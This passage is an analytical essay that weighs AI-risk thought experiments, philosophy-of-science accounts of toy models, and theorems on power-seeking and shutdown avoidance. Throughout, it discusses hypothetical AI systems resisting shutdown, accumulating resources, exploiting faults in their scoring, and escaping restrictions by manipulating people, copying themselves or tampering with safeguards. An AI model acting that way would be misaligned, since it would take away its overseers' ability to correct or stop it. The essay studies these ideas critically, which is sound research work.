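The existence-proof defence best supports the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* claims only that "there exists at least one possible agent" of this kind, and says that this implies nothing about what researchers would want to build. The thesis is meant to refute the idea that any sufficiently intelligent machine would see that paperclips are pointless and come to value all conscious life instead.

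Arbital's argument begins with rich aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People could work out how to make a lot of paperclips without special difficulty, and they would also remember to eat and do whatever research helped. Working out which actions lead to more paperclips is the same factual problem with or without the aliens. So an agent whose actions simply followed the answer could, in principle, solve it just as well without payment.

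Another argument appeals to the number of possible minds. If a million bits are enough to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possibilities, and at least one of them may well pursue paperclips. A critic on Arbital called such arguments "crude intuition pumps". The critic's counterexample was that there are infinitely many integers, yet a theorem rules out any of them having two different prime factorizations. Some undiscovered theorem might likewise show that great intelligence restricts an agent's goals. Yudkowsky replied that this is only the first and weakest of six arguments on the page. The page concedes that the argument would do very little to persuade a sceptic, since the same reasoning suggests that some minds believe 2 + 2 = 5.

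The page also appeals to explicit mathematical designs that accept any goal. These are existence proofs in the strict sense, but they don't show that anyone could build the agents. As of early 2017, the most advanced designs needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. If a statement of size n takes 2^(2^n) steps, one of size 10 takes about 10^308, far more than any computer could carry out. Arbital replies that there is no known reason why a practical version could be built to maximize happiness but not paperclips. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that efficient machines will be kind, but it is weaker evidence than a practical design would be.

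Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considered Arbital's 99% confidence in the orthogonality thesis much too high. He thought there was a significant chance that powerful AI systems could stably hold only some kinds of goal, and that human values might not be among them. He also noted that most of the plausible ways for the thesis to fail would make AI more dangerous.

People also disagree about what the paperclip story was supposed to illustrate. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, many readers took it to be about an AI that is told to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a different failure, in which people try to give an AI one goal and its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to them. LeCun can answer the first version by saying that nobody would give such a foolish instruction. That answer doesn't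 address Yudkowsky's version, which needs evidence that training produces arbitrary goals. The story can't provide that evidence because it begins with an agent that already has its goal.

LessWrong's page also concludes that an AI without specifically benevolent programming "will be almost as dangerous as if it were designed to be malevolent", which is a much stronger claim than that such an AI could be dangerous. The conclusion would follow only if AI systems tended to acquire harmful goals, or harmless goals that they pursued without limit, and had the power to act on them.

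### What edge instantiation claims

Arbital's definition of edge instantiation requires much more than a possible case. It concerns "most utility functions we might try to formalize or teach". By that definition, edge instantiation is real only if it is an important practical problem for advanced agents and comes back after most simple attempts to fix it. A single example, such as a maximizer that floods a workshop, can't establish any of this.

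As further support, Arbital describes a series of failed repairs, such as the weight limit on the cauldron-filling agent. These failures suggest that the problem is hard to fix, but the people who proposed it also chose the repairs and worked out how each would fail. A fairer test would have one group choose the repairs and another try to defeat them, and would record how often each group succeeded.

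Several people have proposed goals with this flaw, and when someone pointed it out, they patched the one example or denied that the machine would misread them. This evidence about people counts against LeCun's confidence that designers wouldn't make such mistakes, but it is limited because a proposal on paper doesn't have to survive testing.

Arbital concludes from this that building advanced agents with current attitudes will be disastrous by default. The page also claims that careless attempts are likely to be highly destructive, but the placeholder for a probability beside that claim is empty.

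### The aeroplane windows

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, challenged this step from possible to likely in a July 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He objected to vague concepts such as "optimisation power", "general intelligence" and "goals", and didn't think it was clear that arguments built from these concepts and toy examples should count as strong evidence. He still supported more work on AI safety, but was uncomfortable with how much money and how many careers depended on arguments that few people had examined closely.

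One of his objections is to arguments of the form "most possible designs have property P, so the design we build will probably have it". An aeroplane with 10 windows, each either open or closed, has 1,024 possible combinations, and only one has every window closed. Anyone who reasoned from these proportions would be 99.9% confident that the next airliner would fly with a window open. Similarly, most possible buildings have holes in the floor, and most possible preferences about the objects in a room would involve tearing them apart.

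These predictions fail because engineers don't pick designs at random. If they did, the odds would be 1,023 to 1 in favour of an open window. But if the design process makes a fully closed aeroplane a million times likelier relative to each alternative, the odds become roughly 1,000 to 1 against an open window, by the same arithmetic as for the Outcome Pump. Garfinkel advised asking whether the process that produces a technology tends to produce benign versions of it.

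In a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow acknowledges a similar problem. Training an AI for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other desires a mind could have. Gallow calls this a fair concern but sets it aside, treating the AI's desires as a random draw to see what would follow. The results, like those of the power-seeking theorems, depend on how closely training resembles a random draw.

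Another version of the argument is about plans instead of designs. On this version, most plans that would achieve something very difficult are dangerous, whatever kind of mind comes up with them. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* finds some truth in this, because the world determines what each plan would lead to. But which of the successful plans an AI chooses also depends on how the AI works. Garfinkel's objection applies to plans too, since a search that favours safe plans could find them even if they were rare.

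The aeroplane comparison also has a weakness. Anyone can see an open window, and a test flight would reveal it quickly. If a dangerous AI and a safe one behaved identically in every test, testing would not help developers choose the safe one. The proportion of dangerous systems would then matter again, but among the systems that training tends to produce rather than among all possible minds.

Much therefore depends on whether problems show up early. Garfinkel expected AI to improve fairly gradually and to spread through the economy, so that people would probably see mild versions of a safety problem before extreme ones. Arbital warns that such problems might not appear at all in weaker systems, or might look easy to patch, leaving developers with false confidence. Both are predictions about real systems, and counting imagined designs can't show which is right.

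Garfinkel also pointed out that engineers can train machines to do things nobody knows how to specify, such as recognizing faces or flying helicopters. The difficulty of writing down human preferences is therefore weak evidence that machines can't learn them. But these successes aren't evidence that a system will act on what it has learned, or that a learned score will stay accurate when an optimizer searches hard for its errors.

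### Sound arguments, stretched too far

Replying to Garfinkel's *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, one listener said that the classic arguments made correct abstract claims, but that people had applied them too directly to the real world. On this view, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence are necessary parts of any case for AI risk, and later writers have been adding the premises that the early versions lacked.

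Garfinkel mostly agreed. He accepted both claims in their usual form, but thought they fell far short of establishing a high risk, although many presentations had treated them as nearly enough to do so. He still saw some merit in the intuition behind them, that it would be bad to build systems that are more powerful than people and have different goals from ours, and that small but important differences might be hard to rule out.

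The existence-proof defence preserves these thought experiments by limiting what they are meant to show. Most arguments for AI risk would fail if every intelligent machine became kind, or if no machine could protect itself without a survival instinct. The paperclip maximizer and the coffee robot are good answers to those objections. They remove reasons for thinking the risk is zero, but they don't show how far above zero it is.

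The reply doesn't cover everything Garfinkel criticized. Many of the classic scenarios also assume that a single AI system will suddenly become far more capable than everything around it. He thought that assumption might be false, and if it is, adding premises won't repair the arguments that rely on it. The worry about small differences in goals may not depend on it, because such differences could also build up in systems that improve slowly.

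## How philosophers of science assess toy models

Doubts like Garfinkel's about toy examples also arise outside AI. Economists, biologists and physicists draw conclusions about the world from models that nobody thinks are true, and philosophers of science have long disagreed about when this is reasonable. Much of their discussion is about a model of racial segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling built from coins on a checkerboard.

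### Schelling's checkerboard

Black and white Americans tend to live in separate areas. Schelling suspected that a mild preference for not being heavily outnumbered might be enough to divide cities this sharply, contrary to a common view that it takes deliberate public policy or a strong wish to live apart.

*Credible Worlds* (2000), by the economist Robert Sugden, describes how to run Thomas Schelling's segregation model with coins on a grid of 8 × 8 squares. You scatter dimes and pennies, which stand for members of two groups, over the grid and leave some squares empty. A coin is content if at least a third of its neighbours, including diagonal ones, are of its own type. You move each discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and repeat until every coin is content.

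The grid strongly tends to divide into areas of dimes and areas of pennies, although a coin stays put even when two-thirds of its neighbours are of the other type. Sugden ran the model on a computer with various thresholds and kept getting the same pattern.

Segregation arises in Schelling's model because one move can set off others. Suppose a penny has six neighbours and two of them are pennies, exactly the third it needs to stay. If one of those two moves away, only one of the five remaining neighbours is a penny, or 20%, so the first penny moves as well. Any pennies it leaves behind then have one fewer penny neighbour, and it may drive out a dime where it settles.

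Real cities aren't grids like Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, and many people who dislike their neighbourhood can't afford to leave it. Schelling drew a modest conclusion from the model: "We can at least persuade ourselves that certain mechanisms could work." The model refutes the view that segregation requires public policy or strong prejudice, much as Russell's coffee robot refutes the view that a machine would need a survival instinct to protect itself. Philosophers disagree about whether the model supports a stronger conclusion.

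### Embedded and autonomous models

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, define a toy model as one that is strongly idealized, includes very few causes, and is about some real phenomenon. They ask why anyone should regard such a model as more than "mathematized science fiction". Their answer depends on whether the model belongs to a well-confirmed theory.

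A model of the solar system containing only the Sun and one planet belongs to a well-confirmed theory, Newtonian mechanics, which implies that the planet's orbit is roughly an ellipse. The model leaves out the other planets, but scientists can use the same theory to add them and correct the orbit. Reutlinger and colleagues call this an embedded model. Schelling's model is autonomous, because no confirmed theory of cities specifies what happens when someone adds incomes, landlords and mortgage lenders.

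A model can borrow its mathematics from a well-confirmed theory and still not be embedded. In one model of incomes, two randomly chosen people pool all their money and divide it at random, so a pair with $30 and $70 might leave with $20 and $80. Repeated across a large population, these exchanges produce a spread of incomes like that in many real economies. The mathematics comes from the physics of colliding gas molecules. That physics is well confirmed for gases but not for trade, so Reutlinger and colleagues class the model as autonomous.

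The distinction affects what a model can explain. A how-actually explanation identifies what produced something, while a how-possibly explanation identifies something that could have produced it, without evidence that it did. An embedded model can provide a how-actually explanation if the theory behind it justifies the model's false assumptions.

The false assumptions in an autonomous model need another justification, and Reutlinger and colleagues examine three attempts to give one. The first is de-idealization, which means replacing the false assumptions with more realistic ones, but no theory guides this for Schelling's segregation model the way Newton's does for models of the planets. The second is to argue that the model omits only things that make no difference, which would need evidence because income and education may well affect where people live. The third is to say that the model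 describes a disposition, meaning what mild preferences about neighbors would do if nothing interfered. In real cities other things interfere, and no known law describes how their effects combine.

Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that some autonomous models, including Schelling's, are best understood as how-possibly explanations. They don't say this of every autonomous model.

Some philosophers defend the third attempt by pointing out that something can have a disposition that it never displays. A wine glass packed in foam is fragile even if it never breaks. Mild preferences might likewise make Chicago liable to segregation even if landlords and lenders had already divided the city by refusing Black customers. The model would then support a true statement about Chicago without explaining why the city is segregated, because it would have been segregated without those preferences.

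How-possibly explanations can still settle whether something is possible, help students learn a method, and lead to better models. A later version of the income model, in which people save part of their money instead of pooling all of it, fits the data more closely. But according to Reutlinger and colleagues, the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli doubts that people can learn from such minimal models, and argues that a toy model leads to a how-actually explanation only if modellers add true information about the real system. The income modellers did this when they added the fact that people save.

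Adding realism makes a model harder to understand. Reutlinger and colleagues cite a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 simulated people, whose ages, marital status and work histories came from real data. They doubt that any researcher could grasp it as a whole.

### Credible worlds

Sugden thinks Schelling was claiming more than a bare possibility. Schelling also discussed real settings, such as players choosing tables in the cafeteria of a baseball training camp, and a logical counterexample wouldn't need them.

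Deduction alone can't support the larger claim, however. The model's theorem is that segregation emerges if people live on a grid, come in two types, differ in no other way, and meet all the other assumptions. This implies nothing about Chicago. Sugden argues that only induction can link the model to a real city. Someone who knows that Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit are segregated will expect Cleveland to be segregated too. Sugden asks whether Cleveland's geography is any more like Baltimore's than like a checkerboard's. He regards the checkerboard as an imaginary city from which people can also generalize, if it is credible.

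Sugden calls a model "credible" in roughly the sense that a reader calls a realistic novel true to life, meaning that its characters never existed but could have. A credible model's assumptions fit together naturally and fit what people know about causes in the real world. A model whose people are perfectly rational in one situation and follow crude rules of thumb in another has the same fault as a novel in which someone acts out of character. Sugden admits that these criteria are far from complete.

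Hoyningen-Huene, in *Sugden on Economic Models*, objects that the step from model to world is an inference from an effect to a possible cause, not a generalization. A city is segregated, and mild preferences produce segregation in Schelling's model, so perhaps they produced it in the city. The same argument would work equally well for discrimination by landlords. In his view, an explanation succeeds by excluding its rivals, and being credible isn't enough to exclude them. This is a serious objection to using the model to explain a particular city, but it has less force against using the model to suggest what to look for.

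### Isolating one tendency

The philosopher Uskali Mäki compares models to laboratory experiments. A chemist purifies a substance so that nothing else affects the reaction, and a modeller uses false assumptions to exclude other causes. Economists isolate one cause of international trade by imagining two countries that each make a single kind of good. In *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems*, Mäki (2009) argues that Schelling isolated the effect of individual preferences in the same way, by leaving out zoning, collective action and large differences in income.

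Sugden thinks Schelling invented his checkerboard model of segregation and did not reach it by simplifying a real city. He asks what anyone would have to remove from Norwich to turn it into a checkerboard. Mäki answers that a finished model isolates some factors from others, however the modeller built it. The modeller may add things in order to isolate, just as chemists sometimes have to add a purifying agent to remove impurities.

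Models often exaggerate the tendencies they isolate. In George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Suppose the price is $1,000. Owners will sell only if they value their cars at $1,000 or less, so if values are evenly spread, the average car on sale is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer. Nobody will pay $1,000 for it. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold. Real used cars do sell, partly because guarantees and brand names reassure buyers, but Akerlof's model may still have identified a real pull towards bad cars and low prices.

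Mäki argues that Schelling's model describes a mechanism that may or may not operate in a given city. He distinguishes a conceivable mechanism, which fits people's general beliefs about the world, from a plausible one, which is likely to be operating in the case being studied. Plausibility requires specific evidence about that case. An author's rhetorical skill can make a model persuasive without making it plausible. Mäki adds that researchers sometimes study a model's properties without asking whether it resembles anything real, and so treat the model as a substitute for the world.

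The philosopher Nancy Cartwright accepts that models isolate causes but doubts that they do so cleanly. In *If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?* (2009), she argues that economics has few basic principles, so economic models need many assumptions about structure to reach any interesting conclusion. This makes it hard to tell whether a conclusion results from the cause or from the assumed structure, and only conclusions that result from the cause can be applied to the real world.

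### When different models agree

Robustness analysis means changing a model's structure and checking whether the result still holds. Its best-known slogan, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," was written by the biologist Richard Levins in 1966.

Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, distinguish substantive assumptions, which describe the cause a model is about, from auxiliary assumptions, which make the reasoning manageable. In Schelling's model of segregation, the preference for not being heavily outnumbered is substantive and the square grid is auxiliary. If segregation also emerges on triangles, hexagons and the surface of a doughnut, the square grid didn't produce it.

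Sugden objected that testing whether a model's result survives changes to its assumptions only compares models with other models. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen reply that a model helps people reason from assumptions to conclusions, much as Norton holds that a thought experiment is an argument. People who learn that a false assumption made no difference have better grounds for trusting the conclusion.

Philosophers who count agreement between toy models as evidence attach two conditions. The models' alternative assumptions must be false in different ways, so that they are unlikely to cause the same mistake. Some of the substantive assumptions must also be realistic, because otherwise no amount of agreement supports a claim about the world.

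A calculation with invented numbers shows why the first condition matters. Suppose a conclusion has a 50% chance of being true of the world. A model always yields the conclusion if it is true, and has a 50% chance of yielding it if it is false. If one model yields the conclusion, the probability that it is true rises from 50% to 67%. If three models yield it and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 89%. If the three models would all go wrong together because they share an assumption, the probability stays at 67%, because the second and third models add no evidence.

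Cartwright and Sugden disagree even about how robust Schelling's checkerboard model is. Cartwright pointed out that if people always prefer more integration to less, and don't mind whether they are in the majority, the segregation pattern depends on the shape of the space. In *Credible Worlds, Capacities and Mechanisms* (2009), Sugden answered that this is a completely different preference from the one Schelling assumed. His answer is fair if Schelling's claim concerns only people who dislike being outnumbered, but if the claim is about mild preferences in general, Cartwright's example would be an exception to it.

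### Does the maximizer belong to a confirmed theory?

These philosophers wrote about physics, biology and economics. Applying their tests to the toy maximizer extends the tests to a case the philosophers did not discuss.

The toy maximizer most obviously belongs to expected utility theory, which people use in two ways. One is as a standard of rational choice, which specifies the option an agent ought to pick, given its probabilities and its score. An agent that picks something else falls short of the standard but doesn't refute it, so the standard is no evidence that any particular agent will meet it.

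The theory can also be used to describe behaviour. According to Sugden, most economists regard it, "correctly or incorrectly", as a well-grounded generalization about people. Sugden helped to develop a rival, regret theory, in which people also consider how much they would regret a choice. But even if the theory were perfectly confirmed for people, that wouldn't confirm it for AI systems.

Some machines are maximizers by design. A program that lists its options, scores each one and carries out the highest-scoring option is a maximizer over those options, and an engineer can check this by reading the code. But this does not establish that AI systems in general are maximizers, and it leaves open whether a system that learned its behaviour through training works the same way.

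The theory also predicts very little until someone supplies a score. A robot that sits still all day is maximizing expected utility if its score counts hours of stillness. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen cite a similar point by the economist Kenneth Arrow, that utility maximization on its own doesn't imply very much. The flood in the cauldron story follows from the score and the list of available actions, neither of which comes from the theory.

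For trained systems, the toy maximizer is an autonomous model, and by the standard of Reutlinger and colleagues it offers a how-possibly explanation of loophole-seeking. Its link to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, may complicate this assessment. The mathematics of reinforcement learning defines the behaviour that would earn the most reward, and some training methods reach that behaviour in small problems under suitable conditions. The maximizer might therefore resemble another of Reutlinger and colleagues' examples, a model that represents certain particles as hard spheres with quarks moving freely inside. The accepted theory of quarks inspired that model and helps to justify it, but the model doesn't follow from the theory. Reutlinger and colleagues leave open what kind of understanding such in-between models provide.

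How-possibly models can still be useful. The off-switch model, for example, led to a proposal to make robots uncertain about their goals. Fumagalli's condition applies to that proposal too. Whether the change would work in a real machine depends on facts about the machine that the model doesn't contain.

### Is the maximizer's world credible?

The coffee robot thought experiment assumes that the machine is clever enough to plan around its own shutdown, that its designers scored it only on coffee, and that it can disable a person by pressing a button. These assumptions are consistent, but Sugden also wants a model's assumptions to belong together.

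In Sugden's terms, Loosemore objects that the machine with the dopamine drip acts out of character. Bensinger's answer shows that such a machine is consistent, but not that a cleverly built mind and a crudely written goal naturally occur together. Whether they do depends on how engineers give machines their goals, so the story's credibility can change as those methods change.

Toy maximizers also differ in credibility. The Outcome Pump needs a time machine, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender is much closer to products that companies have sold. Someone could reasonably generalize from the content recommender to next year's recommenders and still refuse to generalize from the coffee robot to a household machine.

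Sugden's test relies on judging whether a model is credible, but Carroll's experiments suggest that merely imagining an event can make it seem more likely. A vivid story about a disaster may therefore pass the test without deserving to. Mäki's standard is harder to meet through good storytelling because he requires specific evidence before he calls a mechanism plausible.

Hoyningen-Huene's objection applies when someone uses the maximizer to explain a failure that has already happened. Suppose a trained system exploits a fault in its scoring. A maximizer would have done the same, but the system might instead have found the fault by chance or repeated a trick that had earned rewards during training. Only the maximizer explanation implies that the system would search for a new loophole after its designers closed this one. Anyone making that prediction would need evidence against the other explanations.

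### Which tendency the maximizer isolates

The toy maximizer isolates a tendency to neglect things that the score leaves out and that compete for the resources needed to raise it. It does this by removing everything that might counteract the tendency, including other goals, limits on the search for options, and people who might step in.

As in Akerlof's market, the pull of a score could be real even if the extreme result never occurs. But we can't tell from that pull alone what a system will do overall. In mechanics, a push of 10 newtons east and one of 6 newtons west add up to 4 newtons east. No comparable rule describes how the pull of a score combines with habits learned from human writing, a penalty for causing damage, or a supervisor's corrections. Reutlinger and colleagues raise the same difficulty for Schelling's model.

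Someone might therefore claim only that AI systems have a disposition to seek loopholes. This is easier to defend, because it could be true of a system that has never exploited one, but also harder to test. People know that a glass packed in foam is fragile because they have seen similar glasses break. Similar evidence about an AI system would come from trials that make the disposition likely to appear, for instance by giving the system more options or more time to search. If the claim doesn't specify such conditions, no observation could count against it.

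Cartwright worries about how much of the result comes from maximizing and how much from the structure around it. In the care home example, adding a nurse with separate hours reverses the result, so the structure matters a great deal. Any conclusion we draw from it about real systems must therefore mention the competition for resources as well as the maximizing.

Robustness analysis supports these models only in part. Researchers have derived harmful results in worlds that differ in the number of valued things, the limits on resources and the errors in the score. This makes it less likely that one arbitrary detail, such as the 10-hour day, is responsible. But nearly all these worlds contain an agent that optimizes thoroughly, so they do little to test whether the results depend on that assumption. When Wang and Huang relaxed it, the loss could be tiny. Thorough optimization is what Kuorikoski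 and Lehtinen call a substantive assumption. Further theorems about ideal maximizers can't make it more realistic, so support for it has to come from studies of actual systems.

### What a model of extinction would need

Philosophers have rarely applied methods like these to arguments about AI risk. The closest attempt is *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024). Mattsson works in a philosophy department, but the three do not use the accounts above, and they acknowledge that their work needs a firmer grounding in philosophy and economics.

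Some philosophers of science have examined the claim that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the claim is true, but ask what a model would have to contain to test the argument for it. They compare this to a dispute about a rocket aimed at the Moon. If a critic predicts that the rocket will miss because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't settle the dispute, however accurate it is in other ways.

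The argument for extinction runs roughly as follows. People can't state their values perfectly, and an AI with a faulty goal has reason to take apart its surroundings for resources. People depend on those surroundings, and a powerful enough AI can get around any restriction. From these steps Kovarik and colleagues derive four conditions:

- Things people care about, such as happiness or harm, can't be basic parts of the model. An AI whose two available actions are labelled "help" and "harm" teaches nothing about how hard it is to define them.
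- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
- The model must include outcomes that represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one way around restrictions. The model might contain people it can manipulate, let it copy itself, make its safeguards physical things that it can tamper with, or include possibilities its designers didn't foresee.

They add that the modeller must have tried to represent the real situation with reasonable accuracy.

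Russell's coffee model does not meet most of these conditions. Switching off the person is a basic action in it, and the kitchen contains almost nothing to dismantle. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has more parts, but the things people value are still basic quantities in it. Kovarik and colleagues also note that naive thought experiments about maximizers usually treat the definition of the AI's score as if it existed outside the universe. In a real machine, the score would be stored in hardware that the machine might be able to alter.

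A model that meets all the conditions is complicated. Kovarik and colleagues also want experts to be able to find the AI's best strategy and prove that it is the best, but this isn't possible in any of the examples they use to illustrate the separate conditions. The alternative is to run experiments, which might mean building the systems people are worried about. They conclude that extinction caused by AI could be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

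Kovarik and colleagues' pessimism about simple models concerns one very broad claim about unlimited optimization. Their argument also depends on a list of conditions that they derived from a single version of the case for extinction, although they expect other versions to need similar conditions. Narrower questions require much less of a model, and Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the problem into parts that simple models can handle.

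## From ideal maximizers to trained AI systems

Developers train a modern AI system instead of programming its behaviour directly. They adjust the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well. A result about maximizers applies to that network only if training makes it behave enough like a maximizer. A set of theorems about power-seeking is a good test case, because Alex Turner, who led the work on them, later decided they had almost no practical bearing on AI alignment.

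### The waiting game

In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner introduces the theorems with a small game. An agent can take some candy or wait. If it waits, it can then choose between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. All three outcomes are permanent. Each situation in the game, including waiting, has an unknown reward.

If the rewards are random, an agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to prefer candy or waiting. An agent that cares about the long run aims for the best of the three endings. Two of them require waiting, so waiting is its best move two times out of three.

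The game also lets us define power as the average reward an agent could get from its position, across all the rewards it might have. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of k endings is worth k/(k + 1) on average, so an agent stuck with the candy averages 1/2 and one that has waited averages 2/3. If the candy stands for being switched off, a single state that the agent can never leave, most random rewards favour staying on.

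*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves general versions of this for Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used for his coffee robot. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. The proofs take any assignment of rewards and consider every way of shuffling it, so the rewards don't need to be random. If the three endings have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them, and in four of these the agent reaches the 3 by waiting. In general, suppose one action leads to a set of options that includes a copy of everything another action offers, and the agent can't reach either set any other way. Then at least as many shufflings favour the first action as favour the second.

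For agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, most shufflings also make it optimal to avoid a shutdown state. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, shows that this tendency can grow with the number of alternatives. In one small example, at least three-quarters of shufflings make avoiding shutdown optimal. In Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

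### What the theorems were used to show

Turner and colleagues presented their work as a contribution to the dispute between Russell and LeCun. In their theorems, the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from how the agent's options are arranged and, as in the coffee robot example, requires no survival instinct.

Turner and colleagues also conjectured that optimal agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad counts their paper among the academic defences of concern about existential risk. He says theorists turned to such theorems because informal arguments had failed to persuade sceptics.

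Turner and colleagues were more careful than this use of their paper, writing that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power. Their models have a finite number of states, and the agent sees everything relevant and always acts optimally, which trained systems rarely do. The theorems give every shuffling equal weight, although the paper notes that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. The action that leads to more power is also not always the best one. In one of the paper's examples, with random rewards, it is optimal only a third of the time.

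Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. The theorems come closest to supporting the second, for the modest aim of keeping options open, as when an agent that wants to save the whales would also like to be in a good position to save them.

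One of his objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does nothing except count sheep. Suppose 1,000 such states replace the candy in the waiting game. Waiting then leads to only 2 of the 1,002 endings, so the share of random rewards that favour waiting falls from 67% to 0.2%. Nearly every agent would then enter Dreamland, by the same reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown.

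A defender could answer that a sensible agent would value the sheep-counting states alike because they are so similar. Thorstad sympathizes with this answer, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states. To say how an agent values its options, we need to know something about the agent.

He makes the same point about shuffling values. Suppose someone assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two values would make this person a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffles that would produce a criminal. None of this makes the person more likely to commit a crime. The shuffles would matter only if the person could easily have ended up with one of them, and the theorems don't model upbringing or training.

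Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a similar objection to an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent strips resources from any region of the universe it values little. The modellers choose how much the agent values the region where people live. If they set that value high enough, the agent moves resources into that region instead.

Thorstad's positive case is weaker. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused for sensible reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understood what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do when acting on its own.

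### Desires drawn at random

Shuffling is one way to represent uncertainty about what an AI will want. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses another, a "random agent" that maximizes a randomly generated utility function. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also grants that an AI's desires are random, and asks which choices Sia, an imaginary superintelligence that is perfectly rational, would then tend to make.

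He assumes that we have no reason to expect Sia to like one possible world more than another, that she is as likely to like a world more than expected by a given amount as to like it less by that amount, and that we can't learn anything about her feelings about one world from her feelings about another. Under these assumptions, she is equally likely to prefer either of two options in a one-off decision, even if one is "seize the world's computers" and the other is "do nothing".

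With three or more options, a slight bias appears. If Sia's attitudes to different worlds follow the same bell curve with spread σ, the spread in how much she values an act is

σ × √(sum of the squared probabilities of the act's possible outcomes)

An act with one certain outcome has a spread of σ. An act with four equally likely outcomes has half that spread, σ × √(4 × 1/16), because its good and bad outcomes partly cancel out. The more predictable act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia picks them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

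This bias towards leaving less to chance needn't favour power, because a disruptive new agent might make the future more predictable by ending its own life than by protecting it. Gallow finds two other biases, one towards preserving Sia's current desires and one towards acts that give her more choices later. The second resembles the result of the waiting game, but more choices don't always mean more resources or a longer life. He finds no general bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources. If Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to pursue any of these would delay the delivery.

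Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" the view that catastrophe is the default outcome. This result is significant because the assumption that desires are random was a concession to people who hold that view. If they instead claim that training tends to produce dangerous desires, they need evidence about training.

### What reward does during training

Turner and Tadepalli had meanwhile dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. The waiting game shows why they could. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to its three outcomes. An agent that always seeks the lowest reward waits in four of the six cases, as an optimal agent does, because two of the three outcomes can be reached only by waiting. The argument needs only an agent whose destination changes when the rewards change, a property the researchers call retargetability. An agent that takes the candy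 whatever the rewards are doesn't have this property.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes this as a move from optimal policies to learned ones. But the wider result makes it clearer that the conclusion depends mostly on the shuffling. If designers put the highest reward on shutdown 98 times out of 100, an agent that seeks the highest reward resists shutdown 2% of the time instead of 67%. Garfinkel raised the same objection with his example of aeroplane windows.

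In May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of his introduction to the theorems. He still thought the introduction was "correct in its narrow technical claims", but he now considered it "practically irrelevant to alignment". He also wrote that it gave a badly unrealistic picture of the role of reward in training.

The picture he rejects is that a reward function tells a system what to want. In a common family of training methods, called policy-gradient methods, the system tries something, receives a reward, and the training program then changes the network roughly like this:

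change to the network = step size × reward × (the direction that makes the action just taken more likely)

Reward is a multiplier in the update formula. A reward of 2 changes the network's parameters twice as much as a reward of 1, in a direction that depends on what the network was already doing. Nothing in the formula gives the network a concept of reward or a desire for more of it.

Turner's example is a robot that picks up litter. Whenever it puts some in the bin, a person presses a button that delivers a reward. The reward strengthens the computations that were active in the robot's network at the time, which probably involved recognizing litter and moving it. Later the robot may learn that the button causes the rewards. A reward maximizer would seize the button, but training has strengthened this robot's litter collecting, and it has no evident reason to want the button.

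Some training methods are proven to reach the optimal policy eventually, but the proofs assume that the system keeps trying every action in every situation. A robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself. Training does select systems that earn a lot of reward, but selection for a result needn't produce a desire for it. Evolution selected humans for having offspring, for example, yet many people use contraception. When a robot is trained to collect litter, moving litter and earning reward go together, so training selects just as strongly for one as for the other.

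Turner has since qualified the argument. Developers now usually start with a network that has already learned from human writing, and he acknowledged in 2025 that such a network might think about reward from the beginning, and that training could then strengthen those thoughts. He regards this as an empirical question. He still thinks we can learn something from the theorems about a system that has its own goals and plans towards them. To use them that way, though, we would have to know which goals training tends to produce.

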